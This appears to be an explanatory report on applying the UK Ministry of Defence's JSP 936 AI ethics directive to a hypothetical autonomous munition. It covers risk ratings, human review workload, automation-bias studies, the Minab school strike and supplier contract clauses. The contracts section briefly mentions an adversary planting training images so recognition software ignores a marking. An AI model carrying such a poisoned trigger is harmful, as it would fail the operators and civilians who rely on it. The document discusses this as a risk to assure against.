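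Suppose the team relies on two safeguards in mode B. An operator watching by radio link can call off a dive, and onboard software aborts the attack if the camera detects people beside the vehicle. The team estimates that without either safeguard, 1 flight in 20 would harm civilians. It expects the operator to prevent nine out of ten of these cases and the software to prevent half of the rest. That leaves harm on 1 flight in 400, so the team lowers the rating from severe to major.

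But if an enemy jams the link, the operator can't intervene, and the figure rises to 1 in 40. If half of all flights meet jamming, the average is about 1 in 73, more than five times as high as the team's estimate. The team lowered the munition's risk level by counting on a safeguard that is likely to be missing when the army needs mode B most, so the new level understates the risk.

Even the original estimate may be too low, because the team multiplied the operator's and the software's failure rates as if the two failed independently. Both depend on the same camera, so smoke could cause both to fail at once.

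There is a good case for rating residual risk all the same. Almost any weapon is very dangerous without its safeguards, so a rating based on inherent risk would send nearly all of them to the top of the department, and teams would get no credit for designing a safer one. The weakness is that teams make the first assessment at the outset, when most of the safeguards are only plans. A reviewer should therefore ask:

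- What would the rating be without safeguards, and which safeguard lowers it most?
- Does that safeguard exist yet, and has anyone tested it under jamming?
- Which single failure, such as a blinded camera, would disable several safeguards at once?
- Can a commander relax a limit on which the rating depends, for instance by extending a five-minute search to forty?
- Who estimated how well the safeguards work, and does that person's organisation want the weapon?

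If the answers are poor, the reviewer should rate mode B as severe until tests justify a lower rating. The team should also rate the two modes separately, because a single rating for the whole munition could understate the danger of mode B by taking into account the operator in mode A.

### Tailoring the requirements

Paragraphs 17 and 18 set the conditions for tailoring. When a project cannot meet a requirement, the UK Ministry of Defence expects a "demonstrably responsible approach", and the team must manage the added risk alongside the project's other ethical risks.

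Mode B would need this flexibility. JSP 936 requires people to monitor AI performance during use, at an appropriate rate. A munition whose link is jammed cannot transmit data, and then it explodes. The team could instead fly recoverable munitions without warheads in exercises, jam them, and record which vehicles they would have attacked. Real enemies may behave differently from those in the exercises, so some extra risk remains. The team must include that risk in its assessment, which could raise the rating and send the project to a more senior approver.

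Tailoring lets the ministry apply one directive to everything from a human resources chatbot to a missile. It also lets a team admit that it can't meet a requirement instead of pretending to comply.

When teams tailor the directive, outsiders cannot tell how much of it a given project has followed. Part 1 does not list requirements that teams may never tailor, name an official who must agree to a departure, or set up a central record of departures. A team could also replace a requirement, assume that the substitute works and report that the residual risk is unchanged, in which case the approver might never hear of the change. Teams could prevent this by listing every departure at the front of the papers they submit.

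### Which version applies

The ministry undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. As of early December 2026, the latest public version was still 1.1, from November 2024. In December 2025 officials told the ethics panel that they saw a need to refresh the ministry's approach to AI, and mentioned clearer governance as a possible focus. In their June 2026 letter, the leaders promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" and further work on the legal and ethical framework.

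Public guidance on the ethical assessment is also limited. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a newer AI Practitioner's Handbook that follows JSP 936, but the handbook's content on law, ethics and governance was still in development when the firm wrote. Cockburn and Farrow reviewed the requirements of Part 1 in June 2026 and identified eight areas where the requirements are difficult to apply. They concluded that the ministry needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

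Staff may already have a later version of the directive than the public does. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show that the ministry had issued the directive internally by then, about six months before it published Part 1. The munition's team should therefore ask the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit for the current text and the name of whoever now approves severe risks before it submits anything.

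## Designing the human's part in the system

The rating for mode A depended on an operator who understands the situation and has time to refuse an attack. The team now has to specify what that operator does, what the screen shows and how many munitions one person handles. JSP 936 requires the team to analyse which functions people perform and which the AI performs (paragraph 125), and to state where people are involved and who is accountable (paragraph 58).

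### Allocating functions

A function is a task that a person or machine must do for a mission to succeed, such as classifying a vehicle. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse how they divide functions between people and AI in every mode and at every level of autonomy. The analysis must provide evidence that the system complies with the ethical principles, and that people stay accountable for its effects and in control of them. Teams must also explain how people help keep the system safe and unbiased, and how the design supports those people. The results feed into the safety case and the legal review.

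Some functions are easy to miss because people perform them without anyone asking. An operator whose only formal task is to confirm that a vehicle is a tank will also notice a child walking up to it. If the team removes the operator, nobody notices the child unless the team has listed that function and given it to something else. For the munition, with the radio link down in mode B, a first allocation might look like this:

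| Function | Mode A | Mode B, link down |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the area, time limit and target type | Commander | Commander |
| Steer and search | Software | Software |
| Classify the vehicle | Software proposes, operator checks | Software |
| Look for civilians near the vehicle | Operator, helped by a software warning | Commander before launch, software in flight |
| Notice that the crew is surrendering | Operator | Nobody |
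| Decide to attack | Operator | Commander at launch, for any vehicle that matches |
| Stop a dive | Operator | Software |

The "nobody" in the fifth row is the most useful entry in the table. The law of armed conflict protects soldiers who surrender, but recognition software would still classify a tank flying a white flag as a tank. The team could train the software to detect signs of surrender, though there would be few real examples to train on. The team could also limit mode B to situations where surrender is very unlikely in the few minutes after launch, or drop it.

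### Human-centred design and JSP 912

The UK Ministry of Defence requires a human-centred approach to design, which means finding out what users need, involving them in design and testing, and applying research on human performance. Teams that develop or buy military equipment must also follow JSP 912, the ministry's rulebook on fitting equipment to the people who use it, a process called human factors integration. JSP 936 acknowledges in a footnote that JSP 912, its associated defence standard and its technical guides do not specifically address AI. Teams therefore have to work out for themselves how to apply the established process to software that can give wrong answers with high confidence, or that behaves differently after retraining.

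The process starts with identifying the users, whom the ministry defines broadly enough to include anyone the system affects. Taken literally, this definition makes the residents of the search area users of the munition. The team can't invite them to a trial, but it can consult someone who knows what local farmers drive and when they are in the fields.

The team must then write requirements with acceptance criteria, the results that a test has to reach. A requirement for "adequate awareness" is useless because no test could show that the munition fails it. A better version, with illustrative numbers, might have 20 trained operators each judge 100 recorded approaches, ten of which contain a misidentified vehicle or a civilian close to the target. Together the operators must refuse at least 190 of the 200 bad attacks. They must also approve at least 1,500 of the 1,800 good ones, since otherwise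 operators who refused everything would pass. If the team writes this criterion early, it can still change the screen if operators fail.

Users must also take part in testing after software updates and retraining. Suppose an update makes the munition better at recognising tanks under camouflage nets but worse at rejecting haystacks. Its overall score may rise while operators, who learned to trust it around haystacks, start to approve more bad attacks.

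JSP 936 also recommends that models give measures of uncertainty their users can understand, and that when AI advises an operator, the team identify other sources of information and where they come from. A box on the screen around a vehicle with the label "tank, 94%" meets neither recommendation very well. The operator also needs to know how often the software is right when it reports 94% in this kind of terrain, and needs a source other than the munition's own camera to check the label against.

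### A sample accountability statement

The sample statement below covers one context of use, daylight attacks on armoured vehicles in open farmland with houses along one edge of the search area. The posts and numbers are invented.

| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra condition | The operator has a live picture | Troops have closed the roads into the area |
| Who sets the area | The battlegroup commander, up to 5 km by 5 km | The same commander, who leaves a 500-metre no-attack strip beside the houses |
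| Who sets the duration | The commander, up to 40 minutes | The commander, up to 5 minutes |
| Who sets the target type | The commander, from an approved list of armoured vehicles | The commander, from a shorter list without types that the software confuses with civilian vehicles |
| Who decides to attack | The operator, one vehicle at a time | The commander, at launch |
| Who can recall the munition | The operator or commander, until three seconds before impact | The operator or commander while the link works; nobody after it fails |
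| What happens if the link fails | The munition breaks off, waits two minutes, then flies to an empty disposal point and disarms | The munition keeps searching until its time runs out, aborts a dive if it detects people, then flies to the disposal point and disarms |
| Who is accountable for the use | The operator for each approval, the commander for the mission | The commander for the launch and its limits |

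The ministry distinguishes between systems that "fail safe" and those that "fail operational", meaning they keep working. In mode A the munition fails safe, because losing the link removes the safeguard on which its rating depends. In mode B it keeps working, because the mode exists to deal with jamming. The statement should make clear that nobody can recall the munition once the link is lost in mode B. A phrase such as "the commander retains oversight" would hide the fact that the approver most needs to know.

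The crew in this sample chooses the mode before launch and cannot change it in flight. If they could, an operator with a failing link might turn a forty-minute mode A search into a mode B search with no roads closed and no strip beside the houses.

The UK Ministry of Defence also holds that the operator and the duty holder are not solely responsible for how an AI system behaves. The munition's statement therefore needs an annex that names, for instance, who accepted the training images, who approved the current software version and who keeps the map of houses up to date. If a munition hits a lorry in a field because the training images contained too few lorries, investigators will know to first ask the person who accepted those images.

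The commander who signs for mode B also needs to see the software's error rates before signing. Otherwise, the signature only creates another "moral crumple zone", in which the commander takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

### How much time a reviewer has

An operator's approval is a weak safeguard if the operator has no time to check the target. Suppose one operator handles six munitions in mode A, and each reports a vehicle every four minutes. The operator then gets 90 reports an hour, or 40 seconds for each. With two munitions, the operator would have two minutes for each report. The limit on munitions per operator therefore belongs in the design requirements, and an understaffed unit should not be free to raise it.

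The same sum applies to decision-support tools. Suppose a headquarters has software that proposes targets and four people who review them. On eight-hour shifts without breaks, the four have 4 × 8 × 60 = 1,920 minutes a day between them. If the software proposes 240 targets a day, each gets eight minutes. If it proposes 1,920, each gets one minute. The larger number is worth considering because the UK is building a Digital Targeting Web, in which AI will help to find and prioritise targets across the armed forces. Roughly, a reviewer could make these checks:

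| Check | With eight minutes | With one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image match the description? | Yes | A quick look |
| How old are the image and the intelligence record? | Yes | Only if the dates are on the screen |
| Has the site changed? | Compare one older image with one newer image | No |
| Is there a school, clinic or other protected site? | Search a list of protected sites and a public map | Rely on an automatic alert |
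| Does an independent source agree? | Look for one | No |
| Is the estimate of civilian harm reasonable? | Check its main assumptions | Accept it |

A reviewer can find a reason to doubt the software in eight minutes, but can do little more in one minute than check that the proposal is internally consistent.

Some targets also take much longer to review than the average. If one in ten needs half an hour, the 24 hard cases among 240 targets take 720 minutes, leaving about five and a half minutes for each of the others. Among 1,920 targets, the hard cases alone would take 5,760 minutes, three times what the team has. The headquarters would need 32 reviewers to give each of the 1,920 targets eight minutes.

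Even good reviewers miss more errors as the volume grows. If one proposal in 20 is wrong and reviewers catch nine out of ten mistakes, about one mistake a day gets through at the lower volume and nearly ten at the higher. Reviewers would probably catch fewer than nine out of ten when they have only a minute for each proposal.

Commanders may be reluctant to hire more reviewers when saving staff is part of the software's appeal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program that grew out of Project Maven, to perform comparably with 20 people to a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Savings on that scale could fund many reviewers, but only if someone writes their posts into the requirement before the savings go elsewhere.

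### Experiments on automation bias

Even reviewers with enough time may accept bad advice because it came from software. This tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies is called automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an algorithm's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran one of the largest experiments on the subject in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the UK, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, an adviser then made a recommendation, and the person could keep or change their first answer. The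 researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested. They also randomised whether the advice was right.

People with a middle level of knowledge and experience of AI deferred to it most. After AI advice, their estimated chance of changing an answer was 25%, against 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

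These figures count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so a higher figure does not necessarily mean worse judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose with their AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. The comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

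| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, share of all trials compared | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is more relevant to a weapon because it estimates how often a person fails as a safeguard when the software makes a mistake. Even for the cadets, the estimate is about one time in 12.

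The study suggests, but doesn't prove, that military education helps. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52%, barely better than chance. A person who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested algorithm, so some of what the researchers counted as bias may be common sense. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, the two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed theirs. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software did not flag it. A reviewer who relies on an automatic alert for schools could make that error.

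Both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The results don't show how much of this came from distrust of the algorithm and how much from confidence in their first answers. In mode A, an operator who wrongly refuses a target lets a tank escape, while one who wrongly approves a target may kill a farmer. A designer should therefore usually accept more wrong refusals to avoid wrong approvals. But if operators refuse too many valid targets, commanders will have another reason to want mode B.

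Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias than laboratory volunteers. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on realistic tasks, while many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the outcome and tend to hurry. This is encouraging for trained operators with time to think, but a reviewer with a minute per target and a queue of hundreds has much the same incentive to hurry as the online workers.

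Better software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose the munition misidentifies one vehicle in ten and the operator catches nine in ten of these mistakes, so one report in 100 leads to a wrong approval. If an update cuts misidentifications to one in 50 but the operator relaxes and catches only half, the rate of wrong approvals stays the same. The team therefore has to test the operator and the software together.

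People have died in air-defence accidents both when operators trusted automation too much and when they trusted it too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings also contributed. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the US warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

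### Training people how far to trust the system

The UK Ministry of Defence wants training to calibrate users' trust, so that they rely on a system as much as its performance in the given conditions warrants. The people who decide whether to use the system must also be trained, which for mode B means the commander. Training should include unusual cases that strain the operators and the AI and force them back to older ways of working. For the munition, that might mean a simulated mission at dusk, with combine harvesters in the area and a link that fails halfway through a dive.

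How an organisation describes its software also affects trust. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description had no bearing on its accuracy. Operators who pay attention to test results will do better only if those results are reported honestly and come from conditions like their own.

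Training cannot make up for a bad screen or an impossible workload. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends changes to design and procedures as well as training. In mode A, for example, operators could classify each vehicle before they see the software's label. This adds a few seconds per vehicle, but it makes operators look at the picture. The ministry also recommends that a relevant expert carry out additional checks when AI supports important or risky decisions. The expert's time belongs in the same staffing calculation.

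### Human review before the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts run as high as 175, and many of the dead were children.

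The school stood inside the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base, according to an Associated Press assessment of satellite images and maps in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It was later fenced off and converted. Anyone who looked could have seen the change. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school had been online for years, according to a Reuters investigation republished by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

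The main official finding is preliminary. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike, which officials told the paper probably resulted from human error. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that US Central Command, which ran the operation, then held on to it. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

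Accounts of the human reviewers' actions differ and come mainly from anonymous sources. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new images. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

Later reports suggest that reviewers did have warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the targeting software contained alerts. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

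AI's role is also unresolved. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Officials involved in the unpublished review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays their account in a partisan newsletter, but its headline goes further than the officials did.

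The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, but that was his opinion. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He was describing general practice and didn't say what any reviewer checked at Minab. Both men could be right about the final decision even if the reviewers relied far too heavily on the software.

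The legal accusations go further than the military's preliminary finding. Human Rights Watch (2026) alleges that the United States broke the laws of war by failing to take all feasible precautions, and the UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Public's Radio reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier made deep cuts to a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. It is unknown whether a fully staffed office would have caught this error.

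The competing accounts suggest different remedies. If reviewers saw only old data, more time would have helped only if they had used it to check another source. If they had warnings and went ahead anyway, the software should have blocked the target until someone re-verified it, or until a named officer overrode the block and recorded a reason. A British team can build in both safeguards without waiting for the Pentagon's report. It can show reviewers the date of every image and record, and require a second source for any site whose record is older than a set limit.

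Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). These checks could work well if they use up-to-date sources. Some experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any anomalies to a person, The Decoder reports. But a second program that uses the same outdated database will produce the same result as the first, and reviewers may then trust that result more because it came from two systems.

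The munition depends on a similar record, the map on which the commander marks the search area. If a barn on that map has become a school, an operator in mode A may see children in the yard and refuse the attack. In mode B with the link down, the only protection left is what the team has trained the software to detect.

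## Putting the requirements into contracts with suppliers

JSP 936 binds ministry staff but not the company that builds the munition. If the project team leaves a requirement out of the contract, the officials have breached the directive, but the company has no obligation to meet it. The safeguards that might have helped at Minab, such as showing reviewers the date of every image, will exist in a British system only if someone writes them into the contract.

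The same gap can open further down the supply chain, because a contract binds only the parties who sign it. If the munition's maker buys its recognition software from a smaller firm, the ministry has no contract with that firm, so the maker has to include the ministry's terms in its subcontract.

### Compulsory and recommended terms

Seven paragraphs of JSP 936, which make up its section 8, deal with suppliers. In them the UK Ministry of Defence mixes compulsory requirements with recommendations:

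| Subject | What the ministry's team has to do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Hold AI from outside to the same level of confidence as AI the ministry develops | Must |
| Competence | Make suppliers demonstrate that they can deliver AI dependable enough for its intended use | Must |
| Third-party components | Make suppliers argue convincingly that these do not undermine confidence in the finished AI | Must |
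| Data provenance | Establish and document where all training and test data came from, and that their use is legal and ethical | Must |
| Access for the system's life | Consider terms on support and on access to data, algorithms and models | Should |
| Intellectual property | Consider clear terms on who owns the data, algorithms, models and tests | Should |
| Understanding | Cover what users and others need in order to understand the AI | Should |
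| Export controls | Look at foreign restrictions on data as well as on algorithms and models | Should |

To demonstrate competence, the supplier of a safety-related product has to show that it has suitable people, processes and experience, and provide evidence to support the safety argument. A start-up with excellent recognition software may never have built explosive weapons. The team could ask it to work under an established weapons company that has this experience. Turning such firms away would deprive the ministry of expertise, since CSIS reports that much of the UK's leading AI talent works in specialist companies and start-ups, while the ministry's ten largest suppliers take 39% of its procurement budget.

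The rules on components and data are hard to reconcile. Most developers start from other people's software, and the ministry accepts that nobody can assure it as thoroughly as software made to order. It therefore asks for an argument that the software works, but it also requires provenance for all training data, including third-party data. Suppose the munition's software began as a free image-recognition model whose developer never disclosed the training pictures. The supplier might argue convincingly from extensive tests that the finished software works, but it could not document where the pictures came from. A strict reading of the directive rules out that model unless the team tailors the requirement and accounts for the added risk, such as the risk that an adversary planted pictures to make the software ignore a certain marking.

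The recommendation on access is too weak for the munition. JSP 936 only tells teams to consider asking for the model and its training data, so a team could decide that they cost too much and still comply. The "right of access" that CSIS describes under the directive therefore has to come from the contract. Without it, the team would struggle to meet some of the compulsory requirements. For example, the person who owns the risk must have enough information about a model's assumptions and known errors before anyone reuses or retrains it. If an enemy starts disguising tanks as lorries in the munition's sixth year of service, and the supplier has gone bankrupt, somebody else will need the original data to retrain the software.

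The ministry could avoid this with a licence to use the model, change it and hire another firm to retrain it. Such a licence would probably cost less than owning everything, and it would let a small supplier keep the intellectual property its business depends on.

### Sample clauses for the munition

The clauses below are written in plain language, and their numbers are illustrative. A lawyer would need to tighten the wording, but a project team should be able to state its needs in this much detail before the lawyer starts.

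| Subject | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Logs | For every flight, the munition records its software version, its mode, the commander's limits, each vehicle it reports, each operator decision and the time it took, and any loss of the link. It transmits this record while the link works. The ministry owns the records and can read them without the supplier's help. |
| Recall | While the link works, an operator can stop an attack until three seconds before impact. The supplier demonstrates 300 recalls in a row without a failure, in conditions that the ministry chooses. |
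| Limits on mode B | The munition will not launch in mode B until the commander has entered a search area, a no-attack strip, a target list and a time limit of five minutes or less. Nobody can switch modes or relax a limit in flight. Only the ministry can change the maximum values. |
| Updates | The supplier gives 60 days' notice of any change to the software and explains it. Nobody installs the change until the ministry has retested the munition on old and new cases. The supplier supports the previous version for another 12 months. |
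| Inspection | The ministry, or an assessor it appoints, can examine training data, test results and development sites on five working days' notice, including those of subcontractors. It can also test the software on images the supplier has never seen. |
| Faults | The supplier reports any fault that could affect targeting within 24 hours, even if another customer found it. |

The recall clause needs many trials because a short run of successes is weak evidence. If recall failed one time in 100, a supplier would still have a 90% chance of completing ten trials without a failure. The chance of completing 300 without a failure is about 5%, so 300 successes in a row are good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%.

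The logs clause works much better in mode A. In mode B with the link down, the ministry would have only the limits the commander entered, which the munition transmits at launch, and perhaps film from another aircraft. The contract should therefore also cover the recoverable munitions the army needs for its jamming exercises.

JSP 936 requires teams to constrain what an AI system can do, and gives limits on place, time and function as examples. Writing these limits into a user manual would be cheaper than building them into the software, but a tired crew can ignore a manual. People still have to check some conditions. The munition cannot detect whether troops have closed the roads, so the software can only prompt the commander to confirm that they have.

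Payment terms can also create a financial reason not to withdraw a munition that is behaving unacceptably, for example if the contract commits the army to buy 500 a year whatever happens. The team should make sure it can stop deliveries without a penalty during an investigation.

Adding a forgotten clause later may be difficult. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* notes that procurement rules often limit changes to a public contract after its award. A team that buys a munition with only mode A and wants mode B two years later might have to hold a new competition. It would be safer to include mode B in the original contract as a priced option that the ministry can take up only after separate tests and approval.

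### Monitoring duties and standard contracts

CSIS, a think tank in Washington, examined British defence procurement in 2026 and found that the directive's duties had not reached the contracts. Neither the duty to monitor AI at an appropriate rate nor the duty to keep assuring a modified model "yet translates into concrete contractual terms", according to CSIS. The ministry's standard contract conditions, known as DEFCONs, deal with patents, designs and technical documents. Their drafters did not have training data or model weights in mind. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or retrain the model.)

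A contract needs specific figures, because a supplier cannot price "an appropriate rate" and a court cannot enforce it. For the munition, the contract might require the supplier to test the software every three months on 2,000 recent pictures of civilian vehicles. If the software labelled more than 20 of them as tanks, a named officer would have ten days to decide whether to retrain it, restrict the munition or withdraw the munition. CSIS recommends agreeing triggers of this kind and setting aside funding for monitoring and retraining from the start. It warns that systems will otherwise degrade without anyone noticing.

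CSIS would give routine decisions on retraining to the RAISO. That makes a senior person responsible for the decision, but RAISOs do not test systems themselves. The contract should therefore also name a technical adviser who can tell the RAISO whether 21 errors are a trend or due to chance.

The CSIS proposal for updates needs more caution. If a supplier updated the munition monthly and each full retest took three weeks, the test team would do little else. CSIS therefore suggests a faster route for routine changes, such as retraining on fresh data from the same operating conditions, and full tests for material changes, such as a new kind of model. But the update that helped with camouflage nets and did harm with haystacks would look routine to the supplier, and JSP 936 requires tests of existing behaviour after an update partly to catch such losses. The faster route could skip some paperwork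 and flight trials, but it should keep a fixed set of old cases that every version must pass.

CSIS also wants standard clauses to protect the ministry if a supplier fails or leaves the market:

- A neutral third party would hold copies of the training data, weights and settings in escrow, and release them to the ministry if the supplier failed or refused access.
- The ministry could step in to run the service, or hand it to a successor that the contract already named.
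- The supplier would have to give a minimum period of notice before withdrawing the service or materially changing it.
- The supplier would disclose the outside models and components in its product, and the countries where the computing takes place, both at the award and whenever these materially changed.

Copies held in escrow are useful only if another firm can rebuild the munition's software from them. The ministry should have such a firm try this once a year, since a model without its settings or documentation may be of little use.

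Standard clauses have become more useful because the ministry is buying faster. In April 2026 it opened a three-month route for software, AI and off-the-shelf products. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. Three months leaves little time to negotiate terms for model weights from scratch, especially for a buyer who has never done it. Parliament's Defence Committee found in 2025 that AI expertise had limited influence on decisions about what to buy. A specialist buying team called Commercial X has helped develop a "How to buy AI" course, but CSIS thinks current training cannot keep up with the volume of purchases ahead.

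### The Handbook and the Model Arena

The *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which the Defence AI Centre published in 2026, gives suppliers a fuller picture of what the ministry expects. Whittaker describes it in *AI and Defence* for clients of the law firm Burges Salmon. Suppliers do not have to appoint a RAISO, though he expects many to need someone in a similar role to deal with the ministry's RAISO. The Centre wants technical staff, business staff and users to take part in a project, so that people test the system from both an operational and a technical point of view.

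Much of the Handbook concerns documents. A model card briefly records a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. A system card describes the whole system around the model, including the environment where people use it, and data cards describe the data. For the munition, the model card might record how often the software mistakes a lorry for a tank. The system card would have to include the fact that the operator sees the picture on a small screen, over a link that an enemy may jam. The Centre treats assurance as a cycle, so suppliers should expect to update the cards for as long as the munition is in service.

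The Handbook's templates do not bind a supplier until a contract refers to them. A team could partly make up for the unfinished material on law and ethics by using the system card template in The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*. The template is for AI that outside suppliers build, and it covers legal and ethical questions, the supply chain, performance and security.

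The AI Model Arena, which went live in March 2026, lets the ministry compare products before it buys them. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a secure platform, developed with the British company Advai, that can test up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Suppliers submit their models and receive feedback, and the best models go on to further development and procurement. More thorough testing follows before a system is deployed.

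One competition in the Arena comes close to the hypothetical munition. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* invited suppliers to provide object recognition for autonomous drones that operate over land as part of a swarm. The first stage ran for 25 days from 16 September. The second, in the last half of October, was to involve suppliers working more closely with military users, and a third is due in early 2027. The ministry promised to judge suppliers on how their models perform rather than on written proposals alone. The notice mentions "multiple layers of decision-making behaviour" as a later aim, but not how people would supervise the swarm.

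Testing models directly is clearly better than reading sales documents, but which model scores higher depends on the mix of test images. Suppose two models each examine 200 tanks and 200 lorries. Model X recognises 95% of the tanks and mistakes 2% of the lorries for tanks. Model Y recognises 90% of the tanks and mistakes 0.5% of the lorries. X scores higher, with 386 images right to Y's 379. But if the real search area contains five tanks and 200 lorries, X would report about nine vehicles as tanks, four of them lorries. Y would report five or six, one of them a lorry. Y is much better for mode B, but the team would learn this only if it asked for the separate error rates and estimated what its own search areas contain.

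CSIS wants the Arena to become permanent, with its own funding and a published plan that suppliers can follow. It also found no defined way to use Arena results when monitoring a system in service. The munition's contract could set one out by making the Arena results the baseline for the three-monthly test.

### Buying AI from abroad

When the ministry uses AI from another country, the RAISO must be satisfied that the AI meets the UK's 2022 policy, and there must be a statement of AI ethics assurance. Paragraph 113 of JSP 936 applies this duty even if British staff train the AI further. A munition built in Britain is therefore covered if its recognition model came from California, but the RAISO may not know the model's origin unless the contract requires the supplier to disclose it. The rule is less strict for British AI that the ministry shares or exports. The RAISO *should* check, as far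 as possible, that the recipient will use it in line with the policy.

A foreign supplier may refuse to open its model to inspection, for commercial reasons or because its own government forbids it. The directive allows teams to accept less than full visibility if they have good reason, but they should then find another way to understand the system well enough. For the munition, they could test the software on thousands of the ministry's own images. These tests can show how often it fails in familiar conditions, but they are unlikely to reveal a hidden weakness that only an adversary knows how to trigger.

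Another risk is that a foreign government could use export controls on the model to block an update or forbid the British army to modify the software, and the munition would slowly go out of date. CSIS reports that the UK is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign AI, with a £500 million unit to back British AI companies and a March 2026 directive for departments to prioritise UK suppliers of AI.

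The Ministry of Defence's agreement with Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis and AI software, shows how hard it may be to put requirements into a contract with an established supplier. In December 2025 the ministry awarded Palantir a follow-on contract worth £240 million without a competition. The software supports "live operational decision making", according to the ministry's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026). UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award* reports that Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, justified the direct award by citing a lack of viable alternatives and the need for compatibility with existing systems. Both reasons may be sound, but they will probably be stronger when the contract ends in 2029, after three more years of building on the same software. Terms that require a supplier to help move data and models to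 a competitor are easiest to get before the first contract, while the ministry can still choose another supplier.

Outsiders cannot check whether the Palantir contract contains such terms. The Procurement Act 2023 requires departments to publish contracts within 90 days or state publicly why they are withholding them. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) reports that the ministry did neither and later blamed an administrative error.

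### When the supplier sets limits

Suppliers may set their own terms. Hogan Lovells gives the example of a fictional product, Raven Assist, which sorts sensor data for a British defence organisation. The supplier's terms forbid using it to select targets or guide lethal force, and let the supplier suspend the service if the customer breaks them. At first, analysts use it well away from live operations. Then a contractor connects it to another system, and its output becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer argues that a human made the decision. The supplier replies that its restriction was meant to keep the product further from lethal decisions than that.

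The lawyers conclude that a phrase like "no lethal targeting" is too vague once a tool is part of a larger system. They advise suppliers who care about a limit to build it into the product, through access permissions, approval routes and hard technical constraints.

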